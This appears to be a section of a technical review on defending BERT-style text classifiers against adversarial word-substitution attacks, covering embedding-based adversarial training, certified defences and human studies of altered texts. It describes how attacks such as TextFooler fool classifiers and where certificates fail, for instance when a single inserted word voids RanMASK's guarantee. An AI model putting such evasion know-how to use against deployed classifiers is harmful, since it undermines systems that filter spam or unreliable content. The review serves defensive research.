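The other embedding-trained models show a similar pattern, with more exceptions. The table gives gains over the undefended model under TextFooler, in percentage points.

| Comparison | PGD | FreeLB | TAVAT | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, AG News | +5.7 | +12.5 | +11.9 | +12.7 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues, AG News | +16.7 | +11.8 | +19.2 | −1.3 |
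| Hoang and colleagues, AG News (BERT) | – | +13.1 | – | +10.7 |
| Li and colleagues, IMDB | +15.7 | +19.1 | +17.9 | +8.9 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues, IMDB | +1.8 | +3.0 | +2.9 | −1.5 |
| Hoang and colleagues, IMDB (BERT) | – | +17.0 | – | +13.4 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues, SST-2 | +4.8 | +1.8 | +3.8 | +2.8 |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues, QNLI | +2.5 | +5.6 | +3.8 | −3.5 |
| Raina and colleagues, MR | +2.1 | +1.7 | – | – |
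| Wang and Lin, average of 16 combinations | +1.4 | +1.7 | +3.0 | – |

TAVAT is the most consistent of the embedding-trained models. It beat the undefended model in 15 of Wang and Lin's 16 combinations under TextFooler, and in all the other rows where it appears, but its gains on short texts are small.

InfoBERT is the least reliable of these models. In the TextDefender results, it gained as much as FreeLB on AG News, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues found no gain on that dataset. Formento and colleagues had found that InfoBERT became robust only after they retuned its inner training steps, which may explain some of the disagreement. On Adversarial GLUE, InfoBERT lowered RoBERTa's score by four points.

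PGD sometimes lowers clean accuracy. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that it lowered BERT's from 92.3% to 89.1% on SST-2 and from 90.6% to 87.0% on QNLI, while FreeLB lowered it by at most one point. This fits their estimate that PGD puts more weight on the shifted texts. Wang and Lin, who used smaller steps (0.03 instead of 0.04), saw no such loss with BERT on SST-2. PGD was also the slowest to train in their tests, taking about two to three times as long as FreeLB.

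### FreeLB++ and a limit that may not matter

FreeLB++ drops FreeLB's projection and takes more steps. In the TextDefender results, it beat FreeLB under TextFooler by 20 points on AG News and 16 on IMDB, but it scored slightly lower under BERT-Attack on AG News (41.8% against 43.9%).

Li and colleagues explained the improvement by varying the limit ε on AG News. These are accuracies under attack, in percent:

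| Limit ε | PGD: TextFooler | PGD: BERT-Attack | FreeLB: TextFooler | FreeLB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| None | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

A looser limit helped both PGD and FreeLB under TextFooler. Under BERT-Attack it helped only PGD, which caught up with FreeLB and then stopped improving. The low BERT-Attack score for FreeLB++ therefore doesn't seem to be due to chance in one training run. Every embedding-trained model in the TextDefender tests, however loose its limit, scored about 45% or lower under that attack on AG News.

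The last two rows are identical for a simple reason. Each step has length α, so after t steps

‖δ_t‖ ≤ ‖δ_0‖ + tα

If the right-hand side is below ε, the projection has no effect, and the number and size of the steps determine how large the shift can get.

The later benchmarks by Wang and Lin and by Raina and colleagues both used TextDefender's default settings for FreeLB, which are five steps of 0.03, a random start of size 0.05 and a limit of 1. With these settings the shift can reach at most 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20, a fifth of the limit. FreeLB doesn't train on the shift after its last step, so the farthest point it uses is 0.17. The limit therefore had no effect, and the model labelled FreeLB in both papers is in effect FreeLB++ with five steps. If anything held it back, it was the short search.

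Even 30 steps of 0.03 would stay within a limit of 1, since 0.05 + 30 × 0.03 = 0.95. If FreeLB++ used the default step size, the number of steps set it apart from the later versions of FreeLB.

The comparison within TextDefender also favoured FreeLB++ more than it appears to. Li and colleagues say that the limit on perturbation size is usually very small, and cite the FreeLB paper for a value of 0.01. But in that paper, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used limits of 0.15 to 0.6 on eight GLUE tasks, and 0.01 only on a ninth, WNLI. The plain FreeLB in the main TextDefender results scored 31.6% under TextFooler and 43.9% under BERT-Attack, which closely matches the row for a limit of 0.01. With a limit of 1, it would have scored about 45.8% under TextFooler, and FreeLB++ would have led by about six points instead of 20.

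### More steps are not always better

When Li and colleagues varied the number of steps without a limit, clean accuracy peaked at five steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD, then fell. They suggest that very long searches produce vectors too unlike the original text, so the model learns from examples that no longer resemble its task.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues varied the number of steps while keeping the total distance fixed. They trained BERT with PGD, using from two steps of 0.2 to seven of about 0.057, which kept the number of steps times the step size at 0.4. Robustness was best at five or six steps, so there seems to be little reason to take dozens of tiny steps over a fixed distance. FreeLB++ may gain from its 30 steps mainly because they cover more distance.

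In the same paper, larger steps on the short texts of SST-2 raised accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy, and training failed altogether when the steps were very large. FreeLB tolerated larger steps than PGD did. The drop in clean accuracy contradicts the TextDefender finding that a looser limit barely lowers clean accuracy, but that finding comes from AG News, whose texts are longer.

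### Do other groups find the same gain?

*GenFighter* (2024) introduces a defence that paraphrases unusual texts before classifying them. It also reports an independent test of FreeLB++ that used published code and default settings. The table also includes the AG News results from Formento and colleagues and from Raman and colleagues. All models are BERT.

| Comparison | Dataset | No defence, TextFooler (%) | FreeLB++, TextFooler (%) | Gain, TextFooler | Gain, BERT-Attack |
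|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AG News | 19.1 | 51.5 | +32.4 | +14.6 |
| Formento and colleagues | AG News | 30.4 | 52.8 | +22.4 | – |
| *GenFighter* | AG News | 46.7 | 58.2 | +11.5 | +15.1 |
| Raman and colleagues | AG News | 37.5 | 43.5 | +6.0 | – |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB | 10.3 | 45.3 | +35.0 | +34.1 |
| *GenFighter* | IMDB | 8.8 | 22.1 | +13.3 | +18.7 |
| *GenFighter* | SST-2 | 26.3 | 37.5 | +11.2 | +17.7 |

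FreeLB++ helped every time, so other groups can reproduce some of its effect. Under TextFooler, however, the gain was between a fifth and two-thirds of the original in the repeats on AG News, and less than half of the original in the repeat on IMDB. Two of the three repeats on AG News also gave a smaller gain than Hoang and colleagues measured for plain FreeLB. The evidence that FreeLB++ improves on plain FreeLB still comes mostly from the original experiment, although these results don't show that plain FreeLB is better, because the attacks and baselines differ.

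FreeLB++ also lost its first place. In the *GenFighter* results for BERT on IMDB, Flooding-X kept 31.9% accuracy under TextFooler, ten points more than FreeLB++. RanMASK kept 48.1%, though the paper describes a version that uses majority voting, which makes the attack's search harder.

With RoBERTa, FreeLB++ training broke down on two datasets. Clean accuracy was 33.4% on four-class AG News and 51.8% on two-class SST-2, little better than guessing. On IMDB, training worked and raised accuracy under TextFooler from 8.6% to 19.0%. The failures fit Zhu, Liu and colleagues' warning that training collapses when the shifts are too large. If the defaults followed the TextDefender paper, training used 30 steps on AG News and only ten on IMDB, which would explain why it worked only on IMDB. FreeLB++ will probably need retuning for a new model.

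### Has anyone checked for an illusion of robustness?

When Raina and colleagues recalibrated their five-step version of plain FreeLB before the attack, its small gain remained. It also did one to four points better than the undefended model under the three other attacks they used. After recalibration, FreeLB combined with high-temperature training kept 25.17% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly less than high-temperature training alone.

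Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, and neither the TextDefender paper nor *GenFighter* describes recalibrating it. This is the most important missing check, because FreeLB++ shows the largest gains in this family. There is some reason to think those gains are real. FreeLB rescales the gradient it uses to adjust the embedding shift, but not the parameter updates, whose rescaling caused the overconfidence that Raina and colleagues found. In the AG News tests, attacks on FreeLB++ also used only about 10% more queries than attacks on plain FreeLB. On IMDB, however, they used 70% more, so the attacks' search may still have been blocked there.

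### Explaining the disagreement

TextDefender capped the share of words the attack could change and Wang and Lin did not, which may explain why their results differ. The cap seems to matter little on short texts, though. On SST-2, FreeLB gained 4.2 points with a 15% cap, and 2.0 and 4.4 points without one in two tests of BERT. The cap may matter more on long reviews, such as those in IMDB. In Hoang and colleagues' IMDB tests, FreeLB raised the attack's average number of queries from 439 to 670, but an attack with no cap could keep changing words until it succeeded. Testing FreeLB on IMDB with and without the cap, with everything else the same, would show whether the cap matters there.

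The number of steps probably explains some, but not most, of the gap between the 2021 and 2025 results. Moving from a limit of 1 to the full FreeLB++ settings added about six points on AG News. In the tests by Formento and colleagues, FreeLB++ gained little on one-sentence reviews, even with the TextDefender limits on the attack.

The dataset seems to have the strongest influence on the gains. FreeLB++ gained far more on AG News than on single sentences in those tests, and plain FreeLB gained 12 points on AG News but only two on SST-2 in the results of Zhu, Liu and colleagues. The amount of training data is a poor explanation, because Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained on 67,349 SST-2 examples and Wang and Lin on only 6,920, yet their gains were almost equal. Smaller shifts to the words of short texts don't explain the difference either. All the words in a text share one limit, so an evenly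 spread shift is about three times larger per word in a 19-word sentence than in a 208-word review.

A more likely reason is that long texts contain more clues to their class. If training makes a model slightly less sensitive to each word, an attack needs many extra swaps on a long text but perhaps only one or two on a single sentence. The *GenFighter* results are a problem for this explanation, because FreeLB++ gained about as much on SST-2 as on the two datasets of longer texts.

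Tuning widened the gap in the other direction. Li and colleagues tuned FreeLB++ against the same attacks they used in their final test, while plain FreeLB apparently ran with a very tight limit. Later groups mostly used default settings that nobody had tuned for their datasets.

### Would real substitutions work better?

Wang and Lin, like Raina and colleagues, mention the common explanation that the results are modest because shifted vectors don't represent real word swaps. The norm ablation gives this some support, since a larger region helped against TextFooler. But restricting the shifts to synonyms, as DNE and ASCC do, isn't enough by itself. In the TextDefender tests on AG News, these two methods did slightly worse than FreeLB under TextFooler with their own synonym lists, and clearly better only with the attacker's.

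Zhu, Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They first let the model learn how much weight to give each PGD step, which raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 13.0% to 16.1%. They then added texts altered by TextFooler to the training data, and accuracy rose to 52.5%. With RoBERTa, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 59.1%. SemRoDe and ADPMIXUP, two defences designed to train on altered texts, had accuracies of 40.2% and 67.9% with BERT.

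These gains are far larger than any that embedding shifts alone have achieved on single sentences. However, the training texts came from the same attack used in the test, and the authors warn that altered texts leak the attacker's word lists. The results also don't include a model trained on the altered texts without embedding shifts, so they don't show whether PGD contributed to the gains.

A2T, the greedy synonym attack designed for use during training, would allow a cleaner test. It takes little enough computation to generate new word swaps as the model changes, and a researcher could give it a different synonym source from the attacker's. Neither TextDefender nor Wang and Lin's benchmark includes a model trained with A2T, so it remains an open question whether training on real word swaps works better than training on shifted vectors when the defender doesn't know the attacker's word list.

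## What certified defences prove, and how that compares with surviving an attack

An attack proves that a classifier can fail if it finds a text that fools it, but if it finds none, it may have missed one. Checking every allowed text would rule that out, but even ten words with five options each give 5^10 versions, or about 9.8 million. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10^31 versions per IMDB review. A certified defence instead calculates a limit on how far any allowed word swaps could move the classifier's scores. If the right class still scores highest at that limit, no allowed version of the text can fool the classifier.

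### Interval bound propagation on a small layer

Jia and colleagues adapted interval bound propagation (IBP) from computer vision, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). Jia and colleagues' version replaces each word's vector with a box that runs from the smallest to the largest value of any allowed word in each coordinate. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network can take.

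In this invented example, a one-word review says "great", and an attacker may change it to "good" or "fine". Each word has a vector of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The network has two units, and its output is the lead of "positive" over "negative":

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

lead = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5

| | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
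| good | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| fine | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| IBP range | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 4.5 |

The lowest possible h₁ combines the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. The lowest lead combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5. This is above zero, so no allowed swap can change the answer. For a text of ten words, which has ten boxes, the calculation still takes about two passes through the network.

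The range is wider than necessary because the box includes points such as (2, 1) that belong to no word. For all three real words, h₁ is exactly 2. If the constant in the last formula were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the true lead would never fall below 0.5, but IBP's lower limit would be −0.5, so it could not certify the review.

This slack accumulates from layer to layer, so IBP certifies almost nothing unless training keeps the ranges narrow. Jia and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss the boxes allow, starting with tiny boxes and gradually enlarging them. The model also learned a transformation of the word vectors that fits synonyms tightly into a box. Without this transformation, they could certify at most 52.2% of their IMDB development reviews.

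### A lower and an upper limit

Certified accuracy is the share of all test texts that a model classifies correctly and for which the proof covers every allowed change. For the same texts and the same set of changes,

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy against every allowed change ≤ accuracy under a particular attack

The middle quantity is the one that matters, and it is usually impossible to measure. Certified accuracy can be too low because the ranges are loose, and accuracy under attack too high because the search is incomplete. Jia and colleagues measured both limits for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews, using the genetic attack for the upper one:

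| Training | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| Data augmentation | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| IBP | 74.2 | 75.0 |

The IBP-trained model's true figure must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.8 percentage points. The augmented model's true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Nobody trained this model to keep its ranges narrow, so its low certified figure isn't evidence that it is weak.

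Huang, Stanforth and colleagues worked with sets of altered sentences small enough to check completely. They allowed up to three changes to sentences from SST, the film-review collection behind SST-2, using either keyboard slips or synonyms from a paraphrase database. They compared accuracy under HotFlip, an attack guided by gradients, with accuracy when they tried every version.

| Changes and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Under HotFlip (%) | Every version tried (%) |
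|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, adversarial training | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Characters, IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Synonyms, adversarial training | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Synonyms, IBP | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

Adversarial training against HotFlip looked slightly better than IBP on misspellings, but checking every version of each sentence showed that it was 47 points worse. HotFlip missed little with synonyms, probably because there were far fewer versions to search, at most 5,136 per sentence compared with more than 1.4 million for misspellings. Attacks on long reviews with 50 synonyms per word search far larger sets than either.

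### SAFER: voting over random synonyms

IBP follows the calculation through every layer, so it depends on the network's design, whereas randomized smoothing needs only the classifier's answers. It classifies many randomly altered versions of a text and chooses the class with the most votes. The proof shows that an attacker can't change enough votes to change that choice.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace each word at random with one from a pool of up to 100 related words. Suppose an attacker swaps three words, and each new word's pool shares 95% of its members with the old one's. A random version of the original text then has a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7%, of being one that the altered text could equally well have produced. The classifier gives the same answer to those shared versions. At worst, the other 14.3% of the votes all move from the leading class to the runner-up.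 If q₁ to q_R are the overlaps for the R words an attacker may swap, the leader is therefore safe when

leader's vote share − runner-up's vote share > 2 × (1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R)

Three swaps require a lead of more than 28.5 percentage points. Ten swaps with the same overlap require more than 80.

SAFER can certify reviews of more than 200 words in which an attacker may swap every word, because many words share the same pool. Ye and colleagues build each word's pool from all the words linked to it by a chain of synonyms. If this whole group has 100 words or fewer, all its members have the same pool, so swapping one for another doesn't change the voting.

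Jia and colleagues found a chain in their own synonym lists that linked 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The maximum pool size is therefore a compromise. For a convolutional network on IMDB, a maximum of 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. A maximum of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and a maximum of 1,000 gave only 67.5% and 65.1%, presumably because the larger pools grouped words with different meanings.

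A text has too many possible versions to count every vote, so Ye and colleagues estimate the votes from 5,000 random versions. To certify a text in a two-class task with 99% confidence, they require an extra lead of about 4.6 points. Because it relies on sampling, the guarantee is statistical, unlike IBP's.

### RanMASK: voting over random masks

Unlike SAFER and IBP, RanMASK doesn't require a list of the synonyms an attacker may use. It hides a fixed share of the words in each copy of a text (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*). If a copy hides every word the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original text with the same words hidden, so the classifier's vote on it can't change.

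Take a news item of 40 words from which each copy shows only four. If an attacker replaces five words, 57.3% of the copies hide all of them and 42.7% show at least one. Call the second share Δ. Let p be the right class's share of all votes before the attack, and β its share among the copies that show a changed position. In the worst case it loses all of those, so it keeps its majority if

p − βΔ > 0.5

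Setting β to 1 would make this safe for any choice of words, but with p = 0.9 the left side would then be 0.473, too low for a certificate. Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p, which gives 0.516 and certifies the item. They justify this by averaging over randomly chosen positions, but an attacker does not choose at random. The classifier is probably right more often than average on copies that show the most telling words, so β can be higher than p for the words an attacker would pick. The published guarantees are therefore closer to estimates for typical positions than to proofs.

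The reported figures also look one word too high. Zeng and colleagues report that more than half of the AG News items are safe against replacing any five words, and more than half of the SST-2 sentences against replacing any two. Their tables also list a median of one word when RanMASK hides only 20% of each SST-2 sentence. At that rate, about 80% of the masked copies show any given word, so replacing it could affect a large majority of them. The formula therefore can't certify even one change. The printed algorithm seems to return the first number of changes that fails the test instead of the last that passes. If so, the figures should be four for AG News and one for SST-2.

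### What the guarantees cover

| Defence and model | Dataset | Changes covered | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, convolutional (Jia and colleagues) | IMDB | Any number of words, each for one of up to 8 neighbours that passes a language-model filter | 81 | 74.2% of texts |
| IBP, bag of words (Jia and colleagues) | SNLI | The same, in the second sentence only | 79 | 72.7% of texts |
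| SAFER, convolutional | IMDB | Any number of words, each for a synonym with cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | 88.1 | 81.2% of texts |
| SAFER, BERT | IMDB | The same | – | 87.4% of texts |
| RanMASK, RoBERTa | AG News | A few words, each for anything | 91.1 | Half the texts, 5 words as published |
| RanMASK, RoBERTa | SST-2 | The same | 83.3 | Half the texts, 2 words as published |

The certified results can't rank these defences, because they were certified against different sets of changes. When Ye and colleagues ran the IBP method of Jia and colleagues with their own synonym sets, its certified accuracy on IMDB was 79.7% instead of 74.2%. SAFER's lead in that comparison, with the same type of network, was only 1.4 points on 1,250 reviews, which is within sampling error. The highest certified accuracy on IMDB in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*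 (2022) was only 76.45%.

The proof applies only when the attacker's changes lie inside the certified set. Outside it, the model may be safe or may fail on every text. Ye and colleagues write that BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack must be at least its certified accuracy of 87.35%, but this follows only if TextFooler keeps to SAFER's synonyms. In the TextDefender tests, TextFooler was not limited to those synonyms, and SAFER's accuracy on the same dataset was 39.5%.

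Different synonym sets are only part of the reason for that gap. The proof covers only shares of votes, but the main TextDefender results use averaged scores, which one extreme answer can shift by any amount. Voting would have restored the link to the theorems, but it would also have hidden the signal that guides an attack.

RanMASK's guarantee covers any replacement word, including misspellings and words that BERT-Attack generates during the attack, but only when the attacker replaces no more than a few words. By comparison, the TextDefender limits let an attacker change 13 words in an average AG News item. Inserting a single word also voids the guarantee, because it shifts every later word to a new position.

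A certificate that covers more changes is not always better. If it covers replacing any word, it also covers replacing "good" with "bad". For a one-sentence film review, it may then prove that the classifier's answer stays the same after a change that should reverse it.

### The price

The convolutional network that Jia and colleagues trained with IBP had a clean accuracy of 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. The IBP network makes fewer errors overall only if about one review in nine or more comes from an attacker as strong as the genetic attack. It reached only 86% accuracy even on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help.

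RanMASK's clean accuracy depends on how many words it hides. On AG News, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden. On SST-2, hiding 70% of the words lowered accuracy to 83.3%, nine points below the best setting, and at 90% the classifier did no better than guessing. A single word often carries the sentiment of a short review, and at these rates most of the masked copies hide it.

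IBP training took two to four times as long as ordinary training, but certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds. The genetic attack needed over three hours for the same reviews. Smoothing adds little to training time but needs thousands of classifications per text to issue a certificate. To save time, Zeng and colleagues used only 100 copies per text in their attack experiments, so they attacked a rougher version of the classifier they certified.

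Depth is the main obstacle for IBP. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues tested only shallow convolutional networks and expected the bounds to loosen with more layers. The causal-intervention paper confirms this for BERT, where the intervals became too wide to give a usable result.

### Insertions, deletions and recent work

IBP assumes that a text keeps its length, so its boxes can't represent an added or missing word. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, solved this by deleting words at random instead of masking them. Their certificates cover edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. If each word disappears with probability p_del, then r edits can change a class's share of the votes by at most 1 − p_del^r. The leader is safe for every r with

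2 × (1 − p_del^r) ≤ leader's vote share − runner-up's vote share

The largest possible lead, from a unanimous vote, is 1, so p_del^r can't fall below one half. This limit sets the ceilings in the last column of the table. All results are for RoBERTa, with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy, undefended (%) | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED (%) | Words deleted | Median certified edits | Ceiling |
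|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 90% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 95% | 8 | 13 |

The guarantees are strongest for spam filtering, where they are also most useful. Spammers have a reason to add words, and six edits to a 228-word message rarely stop it being spam. On IMDB, where a single "not" can matter, the method lowers clean accuracy by five points and certifies only two edits for the median review. In a new run from the same experiments, RanMASK certified a median of two words on AG News with 80% of words masked. Zeng and colleagues had reported three at that setting, so the new result is consistent with the suspected counting error.

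*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, because long texts can lose more words and still be recognisable. The paper reports that the number of texts in the median certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by one million to ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

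Certificates against character edits remain much weaker. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) bound how much inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change a convolutional network's scores. Dividing the leading class's margin by that bound gives the number of edits guaranteed not to change the prediction. This takes a single pass through the network and no sampling. The method certified 38.8% of AG News items against one edit and 13.9% against two.

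*Text-CRS* (2023) instead draws close synonyms more often than distant ones and certifies shifts of the word vectors up to a certain size. It also covers insertions and deletions, but the CERT-ED paper calculates that Text-CRS's guarantee, expressed as edit distance, covers no edits for texts longer than two words.

The S-GBT method, which Bouri and colleagues published in June 2026, looks like a return to deterministic proofs. For a network with output F, write M_j for the largest possible rate of change along input coordinate j, T_jk for the largest possible curvature, and δ_j for the shift that a word swap causes. The guarantee is

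|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

The inequality is valid, but the second sum only loosens the bound. If M_j is the maximum rate anywhere between the two inputs, the first sum is already a bound, the same one the earlier GBM method provides. Penalising curvature may still produce a better model, but this formula doesn't give the "tighter certified robustness" that Bouri and colleagues describe.

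Their main results contain no certified accuracy either. They report 90.7% as certified robust accuracy, but this is their accuracy under the PSO attack, which is an upper limit on robust accuracy rather than the lower limit a certificate would give. They tested no transformers. For the bidirectional LSTMs, they computed the curvature limit only for the last cell in each direction, but certifying a prediction would require a limit for the whole network.

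*RobustMask* (2025) extends smoothing to models that rank search results, using random masking. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) builds on the CERT-ED formula to offer "proxy" certificates that need less computation. Their guarantees are marginal, which normally means they hold on average over inputs and not for each one.

### Do the certificates reach large transformers?

Smoothing can certify BERT and RoBERTa while keeping useful clean accuracy, but only against attackers who use close synonyms or make just a few edits. None of the certified figures above comes from a larger model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also list deterministic methods from 2020 and 2021 that verify transformers against synonym swaps, so the failure of plain IBP on BERT doesn't rule out deterministic verification.

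In principle, smoothing works with a language model of any size, because the theorems depend only on the model's answers. But the model has to classify texts with most of their words missing or replaced, which usually requires fine-tuning. Certifying one text at the settings used for SAFER also takes 5,000 queries, which would be hard to justify for a large generative model if the certificate covered only two changed words.

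## What human readers make of the altered texts

Accuracy under attack counts a classifier's answer as wrong if it differs from the original text's label. This is fair only if that label is still correct for the altered text. Several groups have asked people to check, and for TextFooler alone, their estimates of the share of altered texts that are valid range from about 4% to 93%, mostly because the groups asked different questions.

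### Which label readers choose

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 adults. They used nine word-based attacks to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first read five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time, labelled each positive or negative, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Participants later saw altered texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning had survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

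| Attack | Correct label (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA (genetic) | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov (greedy) | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| FGA (faster genetic) | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| CLARE (masked language model) | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.70 |
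| All altered texts | 71.86 | 60.33 | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78 | 21.43 | – |

For five attacks, PWWS and the four ranked below it, readers chose the correct label significantly less often for the altered texts than for the originals. These five include all three attacks that take replacements from a masked language model, which can produce antonyms.

The 28% of altered texts that readers mislabelled overstates the damage, because they also mislabelled 11% of the originals. Suppose an attack reverses the true label of a share *f* of texts and readers otherwise err as often as before. Then

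share labelled correctly = (1 − f) × 0.888 + f × 0.112

This gives *f* ≈ 22% for all nine attacks together, 4% for TextFooler and 43% for BAE. But readers may have been right about 55% of the time on BAE's texts because most had become too garbled to judge and the readers guessed.

Each attack's figure is based on roughly 210 readings, so TextFooler's has a margin of error of about five points. The study can't rule out a modest loss of validity for the four attacks that passed.

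### Suspicion and grammar

Readers suspected 60% of altered texts, nearly three times the rate for originals. In the texts they suspected, they picked out 45% of the changed words, or 52% when the researchers told them how many words had changed. They also rated altered texts as less clear than originals, at 2.60 out of 4 against 3.44.

Readers grew more suspicious as the number of changed words rose, but the share of correct labels didn't fall. A cap on changed words, like the one in TextDefender, may therefore make texts look more natural without making their labels more reliable, at least for texts this short.

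The grammar results probably contain a coding error. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers found errors in 38.9% of altered texts and, surprisingly, suspected texts with errors less often (44.6%) than texts without (73.0%). But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, readers in fact suspected ungrammatical texts more often (73.0%) than grammatical ones (44.6%), as one would expect. The same mistake would explain why BERT-Attack appears to have the fewest texts with errors (23.7%) but the most with added errors (55.4%), while CLARE shows the opposite pattern.

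The figure for added errors is more reliable because it comes from a separate question. Readers comparing each text with its original said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6% of cases, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

### When people choose the words

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing words in IMDB reviews. After each submission, the workers saw how the classifier's prediction had changed and which words had mattered most to it. They fooled it on 86% of reviews when they could use any words, but on only 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did even worse.

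The team then ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews and had other people rate the sentiment of the altered reviews. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third, which estimates how often an attack both fooled the classifier and kept the original sentiment.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier (%) | Of these, sentiment kept (%) | Both (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
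| People | 48.8 | 58 | 28 | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2 | 86 | 33 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 35 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 92 | 515 |
| PSO | 100.0 | 82 | 82 | 140,956 |

The figures for sentiment are probably somewhat too high, because the analysis left out 80 texts whose average rating fell exactly in the middle of the scale. They still change how the attacks rank, because PSO fooled the classifier slightly more often than TextFooler but produced clearly fewer valid texts.

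TextFooler found a valid substitution for most of the same reviews, so the human success rate is not a sign that such substitutions are hard to find. More than four in ten of the workers' successes changed the review's sentiment, against their instructions. Perhaps seeing the classifier's score after every change encouraged them to alter the reviews too much.

The average of 10.9 queries also understates the human total, because it excludes the queries that produced the highlighting, one per word, whereas TextFooler's 515 include those it used to rank the words. For a 200-word review, including the highlighting would bring the human total to more than 200 queries. That is still fewer than TextFooler used, but the difference is no longer a factor of almost 50.

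Among the altered texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment, Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between the human substitutions and those of any automatic attack. According to LanguageTool, 35% of the human texts had more errors than their originals, compared with 22% for PSO, 57% for TextFooler and 92% for BAE.

One example shows that readers can still label a text correctly after a poor word substitution. A reviewer had called a film one of the "dullest" ever seen. TextFooler changed the word to "neatest", and RoBERTa's prediction switched to positive. Readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative.

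### How many swaps are synonyms?

Other swaps have the same problem as "neatest". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 word swaps that PWWS made in AG News items. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

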